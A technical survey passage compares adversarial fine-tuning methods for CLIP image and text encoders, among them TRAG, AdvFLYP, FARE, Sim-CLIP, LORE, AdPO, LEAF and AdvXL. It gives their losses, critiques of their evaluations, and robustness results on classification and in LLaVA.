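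Later tests of TGA-ZSR conflict. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained it on ImageNet using the released code. Its accuracy was 37.9% under ten steps of PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, so PGD greatly overstated its robustness in that test. But in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, from October 2026, TGA-ZSR kept 37.7% accuracy at the same radius under two of AutoAttack's strongest components. Different values of β might explain the discrepancy, but neither group discusses it.

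### Limiting drift in the directions that texts use

The October 2026 work introduced TRAG, a method that starts from the question of which changes to an embedding do the most harm. With all embeddings scaled to length one, the drift Δ is the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of the perturbed image minus the original encoder's embedding of the clean one. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the embeddings of texts i and j, the drift adds $(s_i-s_j)\cdot\Delta$ to text i's lead over text j in similarity to the image. Drift orthogonal to every difference $s_i-s_j$ does not affect any classification.

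FARE-style matching penalises ‖Δ‖², so every direction counts equally. Matching predictions penalises mainly the directions that separate the training classes. For small drifts, the penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1}{4\tau^2}\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,\big((s_i-s_j)\cdot\Delta\big)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the original CLIP's probability for class i and τ its temperature. In the cat example, the product of the probabilities is about 0.1 for cat and dog but 0.000009 for cat and truck. Small drifts towards the truck prompt therefore cost almost nothing. Differences between texts outside the training list, such as "Audi coupé" and "BMW coupé", do not appear in the sum at all.

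TRAG tries to cover such unlisted texts by measuring how the text encoder responds to small changes in the class names. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the trainer computes the Jacobian $J_j$, a matrix that gives the change in the text embedding for any small change in the vectors of the name's tokens. If a small change in the input moves the embedding a long way in some direction, TRAG assumes that nearby texts differ in that direction.
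2. The trainer turns each Jacobian into a penalty matrix, $W_j=\sqrt{J_jJ_j^{\mathsf T}/n_j}$, where $n_j$ is the number of tokens.
3. For each training picture, the trainer averages these matrices, weighting each class by the probability the original CLIP gives it for the clean picture. Scaling the average to a fixed total gives $M_x$.

The loss is then

$$L=L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\lambda\,\Delta^{\mathsf T}M_x\,\Delta$$

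with λ = 15. The square root in step 2 comes from dividing a fixed total penalty in the best way. Suppose texts vary along two directions, with average squared changes of 9 and 1, and the penalties must add up to 2. The average worst-case error is the sum of each squared change divided by its penalty. Equal penalties of 1 and 1 give 9 + 1 = 10. Penalties of 1.8 and 0.2, in proportion to the squared changes, give 5 + 5 = 10. Penalties of 1.5 and 0.5, in proportion to their square roots, give 6 + 2 = 8, which is the minimum.

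On ViT-B/32 at 2/255, TRAG averaged 59.6% clean and 35.1% robust accuracy over 16 datasets. The text encoder's responses contributed little to this. Replacing TRAG's matrices with plain feature matching in the same pipeline gave 58.7% and 34.4%, still better than all the earlier methods in the comparison. Assigning the matrices to the wrong class names gave 58.8% and 34.8%. Most of TRAG's advantage therefore seems to come from combining TeCoA's loss with a penalty on drift, and from training for five passes through ImageNet with five PGD steps per batch.

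Feature matching had worked poorly in PMG-AFT. When Wang and colleagues replaced the divergence between predictions with a squared distance between features, clean accuracy fell from 55.7% to 38.3% and robust accuracy from 32.0% to 22.9%. The choice of target may explain why feature matching worked better in TRAG. PMG-AFT compares the fine-tuned encoder's output with the original CLIP's output for the perturbed image, so matching the features exactly would also copy the effect of the attack. TRAG instead uses the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image.

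However, a model whose embeddings drift further can still keep more correct predictions. Under attack, the average squared distance from the original embeddings is 0.27 for TRAG and 0.19 for FARE. Yet TRAG keeps 46.3% of the original CLIP's correct predictions, while FARE keeps 39.7%.

### Better texts

LAAT, the 2023 rival to TeCoA, makes the embeddings of different class names less similar, and TIMA adjusts the margins between classes. If two class names have embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.8, they are 37 degrees apart, and an image embedding that points exactly at one must turn by more than 18 degrees before the other becomes the better match. At a cosine similarity of 0.5, the angle is 60 degrees and the image embedding must turn by more than 30. Spreading the classes therefore forces an attacker to move the image embedding further, but it may also disturb the relations between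 texts that help robustness carry over to new classes. None of the three comparisons by Yu, Xing and the TRAG group includes LAAT or TIMA, so it is hard to say how these two methods compare with the newer ones.

QT-AFT, the method of *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), uses captions written by a multimodal model in place of class names and also matches embeddings, as FARE does. A caption can mention colours, surroundings and other objects that a label such as "husky" leaves out. In the TRAG experiments at 2/255, QT-AFT performed about as well as FARE, with 56.1% clean and 29.9% robust accuracy compared with FARE's 57.1% and 29.3%. Captions may add little because FARE's loss is already designed to preserve the whole embedding. SAFT, from February 2026, uses richer descriptions to build the training attacks.

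Captions have helped more when the starting point was TeCoA's classification loss, as the experiments with AdvFLYP suggest.

### Captioned pictures from the web

Xing and colleagues argued that adversarial fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training. Their method, AdvFLYP, replaces ImageNet with one million image–text pairs from LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures with their captions. For a batch of N pairs, the attacker looks for the perturbations that most increase CLIP's contrastive loss:

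$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N}\;L_{\text{CLIP}}\big(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big),\qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The attack has to optimise the perturbations for the whole batch together. The loss compares each caption with every picture in the batch, so perturbing one picture also changes the loss of other pairs. Training then updates the image encoder to lower the same loss on the perturbed pictures, while the text encoder stays frozen. Unfreezing the text encoder lowered robust accuracy from 37.7% to 33.9%.

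The full version of AdvFLYP minimises

$$L_{\text{CLIP}}+L_{\text{logit}}+L_{\text{feat}}$$

$L_{\text{logit}}$ consists of PMG-AFT's two divergences, with the captions of the batch in place of class names. With $\phi$ for the scaled image embeddings of the fine-tuned encoder, $\phi_0$ for those of the original and $z_i$ for the perturbed pictures, the feature term is

$$L_{\text{feat}}=\frac1N\Big[\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(z)\big\|_F+\big\|\phi(z)-\phi(x)\big\|_F\Big]$$

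The norm is the Euclidean length of all the embedding differences in the batch, concatenated into one vector. Adding $L_{\text{logit}}$ to the contrastive loss raised robust accuracy from 34.9% to 37.4%. Adding $L_{\text{feat}}$ instead raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% but hardly changed robust accuracy.

Xing and colleagues also tested several variants, which help show where the improvement comes from. All use ViT-B/32 trained at a radius of 1/255, and the last column gives average accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius on 14 datasets other than ImageNet.

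| Pictures | Texts | Main loss | Extra terms | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | class names | TeCoA | none | 32.2% |
| ImageNet | class names | contrastive | none | 31.2% |
| ImageNet | class names | TeCoA | logit and feature | 33.9% |
| ImageNet | generated captions | contrastive | logit and feature | 36.9% |
| Web | web captions | contrastive | none | 34.9% |
| Web | web captions | contrastive | logit and feature | 37.7% |

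The contrastive loss does not help when the texts are just class names. Replacing the class names with generated captions gains three points over TeCoA with the same extra terms, and replacing the captioned ImageNet pictures with web data adds less than one more point. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from varied texts, although Xing and colleagues emphasize the web data more. The amount of data also matters, since the full method reached 31.8% with only 100,000 web pairs, no better than TeCoA.

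Fine-tuning on web data seems to reduce clean accuracy less than fine-tuning on ImageNet. In a test without attacks, fine-tuning on 100,000 ImageNet images lowered average accuracy from 62.0% to 60.5%, while fine-tuning on the same number of web image-text pairs left it at 62.1%. But the full adversarial method still lowered it to 55.8%, so better data does not remove most of the loss caused by adversarial training.

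The TRAG experiments cast further doubt on the importance of web pictures. The experiments used ViT-B/16, a CLIP encoder with smaller patches, trained on CC3M, another set of captioned web pictures, and tested on 16 classification datasets. AdvFLYP reached 57.0% clean and 29.0% robust accuracy, below FARE's 59.4% and 30.1% on the same data. Seven methods were also trained on ImageNet, and six of them were less robust when trained on CC3M instead. This comparison somewhat favours ImageNet, because the test sets include ImageNet and two variants.

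AdvFLYP's advantage at larger radii is small in absolute terms. Trained at 1/255, the full version kept 20.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255, compared with 16.6% and 2.5% for TeCoA. Adversarial training from scratch is a different approach that uses far more web data than this short fine-tuning run.

### Results under the same test

The table below comes from the TRAG experiments, which trained every method on ImageNet and attacked each encoder at its training radius. The attack was 20 steps of APGD on the cross-entropy loss and 20 on the targeted DLR loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. AGFT, an earlier 2026 method from the same group as TRAG, replaces TeCoA's hard labels with softened versions of the original CLIP's predictions.

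| Method | ViT-B/32, 1/255 | ViT-B/32, 2/255 | ViT-L/14, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.3 / 38.4 | 49.2 / 26.3 | 64.1 / 40.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 59.6 / 42.7 | 54.1 / 32.0 | 63.9 / 43.4 |
| FARE | 61.9 / 38.7 | 57.1 / 29.3 | 69.1 / 45.0 |
| TGA-ZSR | 58.4 / 37.7 | 52.6 / 29.3 | 60.8 / 40.3 |
| QT-AFT | 61.0 / 39.6 | 56.1 / 29.9 | 69.1 / 45.4 |
| AGFT | 60.9 / 43.2 | 56.4 / 33.6 | 67.4 / 46.8 |
| TRAG | 63.7 / 44.4 | 59.6 / 35.1 | 70.8 / 49.5 |

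PMG-AFT is three to six points more robust than TeCoA here. Yu and colleagues found a gap of 4.2 points under AutoAttack after training on Tiny-ImageNet, and Xing and colleagues found a gap of 1.7 points after training on ImageNet. Three groups other than its inventors have therefore confirmed the gain in robustness. Wang and colleagues also reported a gain of 8.7 points in clean accuracy, but the other groups found gains of only 0.8 to 3.3 points at a perturbation budget of 1/255.

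TRAG scores highest throughout, but its developers ran the tests, and its averages include ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. On ImageNet, it keeps 41.5% accuracy under attack at 2/255, compared with 32.8% for AGFT and 23.8% for FARE. Excluding ImageNet reduces its average lead over AGFT from 1.5 points to 1.0.

The training recipes still differ because each method used the settings from its own paper, which puts TeCoA at the greatest disadvantage. With ViT-L/14 at 2/255, TeCoA is five points less robust than FARE in the table, but Schlarmann and colleagues found it half a point more robust when they trained both with their improved recipe. Although the averages cover different datasets, much of any newer method's lead over TeCoA could come from TeCoA's older settings. This is less likely for PMG-AFT, which also trains for ten passes in the older style.

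### Why the gain over FARE disappears

Yu and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 42.1% for TGA-ZSR and 18.3% for FARE at a radius of 1/255. In the table above, FARE is one point ahead at that radius, and the two are level at 2/255.

Part of the gap came from the test. When Yu and colleagues switched from PGD to AutoAttack and changed β, the gap shrank to 11.1 points. The rest came largely from a weak FARE baseline, which scored only 19.8% under AutoAttack. FARE reached 38.7% in the TRAG experiments and 38.0% in those of Schlarmann and colleagues, who used the same encoder size and radius.

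Xing and colleagues trained FARE on the full ImageNet and still measured only 21.0% under AutoAttack, so Tiny-ImageNet is not the main reason for the low score. Like Yu and colleagues, they describe a training attack of two PGD steps, whereas FARE's own recipe uses ten. The encoder in the TRAG experiments, trained with FARE's recipe at 2/255, was more robust to attacks at 2/255 than Xing and colleagues' encoder was to attacks at 1/255 on all 13 shared datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, the TRAG encoder scored 49.1% and theirs scored 20.0%.

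Limiting the training attack to two steps probably hurt FARE more than TeCoA. FARE's attack must start from a random point and may need several steps to find a harmful direction, whereas TeCoA's loss has a useful gradient from the start. This explanation is unproven because the recipes also differ in optimiser and learning rate, and none of these papers varied the number of steps alone.

FARE's robust accuracy at 1/255 ranges from 18% to 39% between papers, mostly because researchers trained it differently. A hierarchical fine-tuning method from April 2026 is reported to be 6.4 points more robust than FARE at this radius. That would be a clear advance if the FARE encoder used for comparison scores 38%, but if it scores 20%, the new method could still be well behind a properly trained FARE.

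### Which improvements reach LLaVA

The TRAG experiments also tested the ViT-L/14 encoders in LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest of the model. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of COCO images, with an ensemble attack at 2/255.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 101.9 | 40.4 |
| PMG-AFT | 93.1 | 35.8 |
| TGA-ZSR | 100.1 | 42.1 |
| AGFT | 102.9 | 38.4 |
| FARE | 115.7 | 70.1 |
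| QT-AFT | 117.9 | 71.3 |
| TRAG | 116.2 | 73.5 |

PMG-AFT and AGFT clearly beat TeCoA at classification under attack but do slightly worse when used in LLaVA. Their extra terms preserve CLIP's predictions over a list of class names, but LLaVA also relies on image information that those names do not describe. FARE, QT-AFT and TRAG all penalise changes to the embedding itself, and their scores in LLaVA under attack are far higher. For a multimodal model, penalising these changes matters more than which texts the method uses.

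TeCoA distorts the directions of embeddings and leaves their length unconstrained. TRAG's result also suggests that the distorted directions cause most of the damage to performance in LLaVA. TRAG scales every embedding to length one before measuring the drift, so its loss constrains length no more than TeCoA's does, but its encoder still works about as well in LLaVA as FARE's.

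## 2024–2026: extensions of embedding-preserving fine-tuning

FARE is easy to modify because it only matches a perturbed image's embedding to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image, without using labels or texts. Researchers have since changed how the loss compares embeddings, limited how far clean-image embeddings can drift, replaced the embeddings with written answers, and applied the method to CLIP's text encoder. Most of these changes reportedly improved on FARE by a few points, but some of the gains shrink or reverse when compared with other groups' results.

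### Comparing directions instead of distances

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced FARE's squared distance with a measure that ignores the length of the embeddings. They pass the clean picture and its perturbed version through two copies of the encoder that share the same weights, an arrangement called a Siamese network. With $R_c$ and $R_p$ for the clean and perturbed embeddings, training minimises the negative cosine similarity:

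$$D(R_p,R_c)=-\cos(R_p,R_c)$$

They argued that distances in high-dimensional spaces become nearly equal, which makes similar and dissimilar pictures hard to tell apart, and that squared distance favours pixel-level similarity over meaning. Neither argument is convincing, because FARE measures distances between embeddings, not pixels, and the squared distance between vectors of length one is 2 − 2cos θ, so it differs from cosine similarity only in how it treats length.

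The Siamese setup also creates a new problem. FARE's target comes from a frozen encoder and cannot change. In Sim-CLIP's printed loss, both embeddings come from the encoder in training, so an encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would reach the lowest possible loss, −1, and be useless. To avoid this collapse, Hossain and Imteaj use a stop-gradient, which treats one embedding as a constant when the computer works out the gradient:

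$$L=\tfrac12 D\big(R_p,\mathrm{stopgrad}(R_c)\big)+\tfrac12 D\big(R_c,\mathrm{stopgrad}(R_p)\big)$$

The first term moves the perturbed embedding towards the clean one, and the second moves the clean embedding towards the perturbed one.

In this form, however, the stop-gradient cannot prevent collapse. The ordinary gradient of D has one part that runs through $R_p$ and another through $R_c$. The first term of the loss keeps half of the $R_p$ part, and the second keeps half of the $R_c$ part. Together they give half the ordinary gradient, so every update points in the same direction as it would without the stop-gradient. An extra network on one branch would break this symmetry, but the formula contains none. Training probably avoids collapse because it starts from CLIP's weights, which already separate pictures well, and makes only two passes through ImageNet at a low learning rate.

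Hossain and Imteaj put the encoder into LLaVA-1.5 without retraining the rest of the model and found that it did better than FARE. Malik and colleagues later retrained both encoders with the official code for 336 × 336 pixel images and found that FARE did better. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO.

| Attack | FARE⁴, Hossain and Imteaj | Sim-CLIP⁴, Hossain and Imteaj | FARE⁴, Malik | Sim-CLIP⁴, Malik |
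|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119.4 | 122.3 | 108.7 | 106.8 |
| 4/255 | 83.5 | 90.3 | 67.2 | 60.7 |
| 8/255 | 41.6 | 44.3 | 48.6 | 38.1 |
| 8/255, APGD-Ensemble | not tested | not tested | 17.9 | 15.0 |

The attack that Hossain and Imteaj used at 4/255 seems to have been weak. FARE⁴ scored 83.5, about twice the 40.9 that Schlarmann and colleagues measured with APGD-Ensemble, and LLaVA with unmodified CLIP scored 13.5, compared with 3.1 in the earlier test. Hossain and Imteaj's *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applies the same loss to jailbreak images and counts obfuscated gradients among its benefits. This is another reason for caution, because obfuscated gradients can make a weak attack fail without making the model robust.

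In Malik and colleagues' tests with APGD-Ensemble at 8/255, FARE⁴ averages 13.0 on captions and 14.2% on questions, and Sim-CLIP⁴ averages 11.2 and 13.1%. Sim-CLIP⁴ does better on two of the four question sets, with 12.8% against 8.1% on OK-VQA and 21.8% against 19.1% on VQAv2. Its question average is lower mainly because of VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people, where it scores 13.2% against 23.9% for FARE⁴. The tests used a different image size from the original experiment, so they are not an exact replication, but the results give little reason to prefer Sim-CLIP for captioning.

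### Clean performance as a constraint

FARE's loss covers clean images only indirectly, because each update uses only their perturbed versions. The clean embeddings can therefore drift far before the loss becomes small. In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) observed steep drops in clean accuracy early in training, especially at perturbation radii of 8/255 and 10/255.

Their method, Lagrangian-Optimized Robust Embeddings, keeps FARE's loss but limits how far the clean embedding may move:

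$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2\le\rho\,\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and ρ is 0.1, the squared distance can be at most 10, so the clean embedding can move by up to about 3.2. A smaller ρ keeps the copy closer to CLIP but leaves less room for robustness.

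Gradient descent can't enforce such a limit directly, so LORE adds the excess over the limit to the loss, multiplied by a positive weight λ(x). A small two-layer network calculates this weight for each picture from its original embedding. For each batch, training goes as follows:

1. PGD perturbs the pictures as in FARE's training.
2. The trainer updates the encoder K times to lower the sum of FARE's loss and the weighted excess.
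3. The trainer updates the small network once, in the direction that raises this sum.

Step 3 raises λ for pictures over the limit and lowers it for the others. In the example, a clean embedding that has moved by 5 has an excess of 5² − 10 = 15, so its λ rises and the next encoder updates pull it back more strongly. One that has moved by 2 has an excess of 2² − 10 = −6, so its λ falls and the updates give more weight to the perturbed version. Khodabandeh and colleagues also tried adding the clean distance to FARE's loss with a fixed weight, but this reduced clean accuracy more for the same robustness.

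They proved that the constraint limits the change in an image's cosine similarity with any text to 2√ρ. Like FARE's theorem, this guarantee is too loose to protect actual predictions. At ρ = 0.1 the limit is 0.63, and guaranteeing that a class with a lead of 0.02 stays ahead would require a ρ of 0.000025.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 13 zero-shot datasets for ViT-B/32, first on clean images and then under APGD attacks at the training radius.

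| Training radius | FARE | LORE |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0 / 35.6 | 60.5 / 38.7 |
| 2/255 | 54.1 / 26.7 | 57.0 / 29.6 |
| 4/255 | 44.7 / 18.2 | 50.2 / 22.5 |

The gain in robustness is surprising because a constraint cannot lower the minimum training loss an encoder could reach. Khodabandeh and colleagues suggest that the constraint steers training away from poor local minima. LORE also makes more weight updates per batch than FARE when K is greater than one, which could explain part of the gain.

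FARE may also have underperformed in this comparison. Schlarmann and colleagues had reported that, with the same encoder size, FARE reached 38.0% robust accuracy at 1/255, and 48.6% clean and 21.9% robust accuracy at 4/255. Compared with those figures, LORE leads by less than one point in robust accuracy at either radius and by 1.6 points in clean accuracy at 4/255.

LORE's advantage is clearer at larger radii, where FARE's training is least stable. Khodabandeh and colleagues also fine-tuned DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, and tested it on ImageNet with a fixed classification head. With training and attacks both at 8/255, the ViT-B/14 version reached 80.5% accuracy on clean images and 21.8% under attack with LORE, compared with 69.4% and 16.0% with FARE. Their main experiments test classification, and better classification under attack does not necessarily improve LLaVA,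 as was the case with methods such as PMG-AFT.

### Training on a multimodal model's own answers

FARE and LORE preserve embeddings, but a user of LLaVA sees only its written answers. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the encoder on answers, using preference optimisation. Developers normally use this technique to make language models more helpful or safer. They train the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

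AdPO needs no people to choose between answers. PGD first perturbs each picture, again as in FARE's training. The multimodal model then describes both versions. The description of the clean picture becomes the preferred answer $y_w$, and that of the perturbed picture becomes the rejected answer $y_l$. With x for the clean picture and z for the perturbed one, the loss is

$$L_P=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid z)}\right)$$

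$\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's probability for the same answer, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to give the good description of the clean picture or less likely to give the bad description of the perturbed one.

But it doesn't teach the model what to write about a perturbed picture. If an attack makes the model describe a horse as a giraffe, the model could lower the loss by describing it as a bucket instead. Liu and colleagues found that $L_P$ added little robustness, so they added a term that trains the model to give the clean picture's description for the perturbed picture, one token at a time:

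$$L_A=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta\big(y_w^t\mid z,\,y_w^{<t}\big)$$

This has the same aim as FARE but applies it to words instead of embeddings, and much of AdPO's robustness probably comes from it. The full loss is $L_P+\lambda L_A$, with λ = 1. Liu and colleagues first write that raising λ improves robustness, but later, when discussing their experiments, they write that lowering it does.

AdPO changes only the image encoder's weights. To save compute, Liu and colleagues trained the encoder inside a small multimodal model with a 450-million-parameter language model, then transferred the encoder to LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. Averaged over COCO, Flickr30k, TextVQA and VQAv2, LLaVA with AdPO⁴ scored 68.7 on clean images and 28.6 under attack at 4/255, compared with 65.0 and 26.3 for FARE⁴. The lead was largest on COCO, at 47.8 against 40.9 under attack, but AdPO⁴ was slightly behind on TextVQA.

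The scores for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE in this comparison exactly match those that Schlarmann and colleagues published in 2024, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them and ran their own attack only on the other encoders. If their attack was weaker than APGD-Ensemble, or used easier images, the comparison overstates AdPO's lead. Malik and colleagues confirmed that AdPO beats FARE⁴ on clean and perturbed images, but found that both remain weak under APGD-Ensemble.

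Tests with targeted attacks show little difference between these methods. Hossain and Imteaj, and separately Liu and colleagues, made 100 attempts per encoder to force the model to output a chosen text, using perturbations of up to 4/255. Three attempts succeeded against FARE² in each group's test, one against Sim-CLIP² and none against AdPO². These differences could easily be due to chance. No attempt succeeded against any of the encoders trained at 4/255.

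### A robust text encoder

LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, but image search and image generators do, and a single typing error can change its output considerably. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applied FARE's loss to it. Write $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ for the frozen original text encoder and $f$ for the copy in training. For a sentence S, the loss is

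$$\max_{S':\,d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')\le k}\big\|f(S')-f_{\text{CLIP}}(S)\big\|_2^2$$

The Levenshtein distance $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. A limit k on this distance replaces the perturbation radius, and training uses k = 1.

PGD can't make tiny changes to a letter, so the training attack works by trial:

1. It picks 50 random positions in the sentence and puts a space in each, one at a time.
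2. It keeps the position where the space moved the embedding furthest from its target.
3. It tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most harmful one.

The new method tries 100 sentences whatever the length of the original, so it can attack a whole batch at once. Charmer, a stronger attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues also used for testing, needs more trials for longer sentences. Attacking 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds with the new method and 15 to 118 seconds with two versions of Charmer. Encoders trained with the new method were almost as robust, with 59.8% accuracy on attacked news texts compared with about 60.2% for those trained with Charmer.

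The attack cannot introduce a new English word, so "dog" can become "dxg" but not "dig". Without this rule, training pushes the embeddings of different words together, and accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, a much larger drop than with the rule.

The resulting encoders are called LEAF. The table shows zero-shot accuracy in per cent for ViT-L/14. The attacks on ImageNet perturb images at 2/255, and those on AG-News, a dataset of news texts classified by topic, change one character.

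| Robust encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | AG-News, clean | AG-News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Image (FARE) | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text (LEAF) | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

The image and text encoders can be trained separately because each preserves the original embedding space. Each protects only against attacks on its own type of input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test attacks that alter an image and its text together.

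An image-search test used 1,000 COCO captions, with up to two characters changed in each to make it match an unrelated text. Ordinary ViT-L/14 ranked the correct image first for 49.1% of the original captions but only 30.7% of the altered ones. With robust image and text encoders, the model did so for 48.7% and 40.2%.

They also put the robust text encoders into the image generator Stable Diffusion XL without retraining it. When one or more characters in a caption were changed, the generator's pictures then matched the original caption better, as measured by another CLIP model. In five examples with two changes each, the ordinary generator produced something completely different twice, while all five pictures from the robust version resembled the originals, apart from errors such as a wrong number of objects.

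### Which pictures look alike

Robustness usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but not when the task is judging how similar two pictures look. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) showed each encoder a reference picture and two alternatives. They counted the alternative whose embedding had the higher cosine similarity to the reference as the encoder's choice, and compared it with the choices people had made.

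The table gives the percentage agreement with human judgments on NIGHTS, a set of synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, colour and number of objects. The second figure in each cell is the agreement when the reference image is attacked at radius 4/255, the same radius used in training.

| Encoder | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 85.1 / 0.0 | 91.1 / 71.8 | 91.0 / 79.1 |
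| ViT-L/14 | 81.7 / 0.0 | 87.2 / 65.4 | 89.1 / 74.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 / 0.0 | 90.6 / 74.3 | 92.3 / 81.9 |

The robust encoders agree with people more often than CLIP does, even on clean images. FARE's training aims to reproduce CLIP's clean embeddings, and a perfect copy would make the same choices as CLIP. FARE's improvement must therefore come from differences between its embeddings and CLIP's.

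Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that mean little to people and can be altered by tiny pixel changes, leaving features closer to shapes and objects. They cite earlier findings that robust models, like people, rely more on shape than on texture.

Reconstructing inputs from their embeddings gives further support to the explanation. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and changed its pixels to bring its embedding closer to that of a photograph. The result showed recognisable content with a robust encoder but was noise with ordinary CLIP. Abad Rocamora and colleagues reconstructed captions from text embeddings, recovering 46.4% of a caption's words with the robust ViT-L/14 text encoder and 34.4% with the original. But these results don't show directly which features the training removed.

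The advantage on clean images mostly disappears once the encoders are fine-tuned on human judgments. With ConvNeXt-B, ordinary CLIP then scores 95.4% on NIGHTS and FARE scores 95.3%, but only FARE remains robust.

Croce and colleagues also used the encoders to detect pornographic pictures by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. Preserving CLIP's embeddings helped with this task. With ConvNeXt-B, FARE recognised 92.2% of such pictures, ordinary CLIP 91.6% and TeCoA 79.0%. When an attacker who did not know the labelled collection altered the pictures by up to 8/255 to make them seem harmless, FARE still recognised 75.0%, TeCoA 70.4% and ordinary CLIP 4.2%.

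## 2024–2025: adversarial training on web-scale image–text data

FARE, TeCoA and most of their successors briefly fine-tune a pretrained CLIP, usually on ImageNet, which is far smaller and less varied than CLIP's web training data. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues argued that brief fine-tuning on such a narrow dataset makes the encoder overfit to it. They proposed training adversarially throughout CLIP's pretraining instead, on data as broad as CLIP's own. Their encoder, ΔCLIP, appeared in January 2025 and is far more robust than FARE on almost every dataset they tested.

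The attack steps in the usual methods would have multiplied the compute needed to train such an encoder on several billion image views. Some of the same researchers had already shown how to avoid most of that compute with AdvXL, a 2024 method.

### Signs of overfitting

Fine-tuned encoders lose little accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures but a lot on other pictures of similar things. Wang and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs of ImageNet classes that fooled a standard classifier, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from odd angles and in odd places. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures in per cent.

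| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 75.5 | 70.8 | 68.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 74.9 | 19.8 | 39.6 |
| FARE⁴ | 70.8 | 23.7 | 43.9 |

The encoders seem to have become robust mainly on photographs like those in ImageNet. TeCoA's reliance on class names can't explain the drops, because TeCoA was trained on the classes in ImageNet-A, and FARE, which uses no class names, loses almost as much.

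Another possible explanation is that adversarial training removes fine detail from the embeddings, which would hurt performance on difficult pictures more than on easy ones, whatever the training data. If so, adversarial training on broader data should cause the same drops.

### How AdvXL made large-scale training affordable

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, split adversarial training into a long, cheap stage and a short, expensive one. In the standard version:

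1. The trainer shrinks each picture to 112 by 112 pixels, which leaves a quarter of the patches to process. PGD takes a single step of 4/255. This stage covers hundreds of millions or billions of image views.
2. The trainer returns to pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and uses three PGD steps. This stage covers only 38.4 million views.

They tested each shortcut on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, a small encoder, and attacked the trained models with 20-step PGD. Using smaller images in the first stage cut that stage's compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Randomly masking three quarters of the patches instead lowered robust accuracy to 46.5%. Shrinking probably worked better because a shrunken image still shows the whole scene.

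In the first stage, a weak attack with one PGD step led to the same robust accuracy as three steps, 52.5%, with half the compute. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%. An encoder can apparently learn most of what it needs from small images and weak attacks, as long as a short period of harder training follows.

Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains on them with CLIP's contrastive loss, applied to perturbed images, as AdvFLYP later did. The text encoder comes from an earlier, ordinary CLIP-style training run and stays frozen. Robust accuracy was between 62.2% and 62.3% whether the text encoder was base, large or huge.

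### AdvXL's results on ImageNet

After training on web data, AdvXL trains on ImageNet, so its final models are ImageNet classifiers and their scores are not zero-shot. The table compares them with the best earlier model under AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet images. All three models were trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, ImageNet only | 78.9% | 59.6% | not reported | not reported |
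| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

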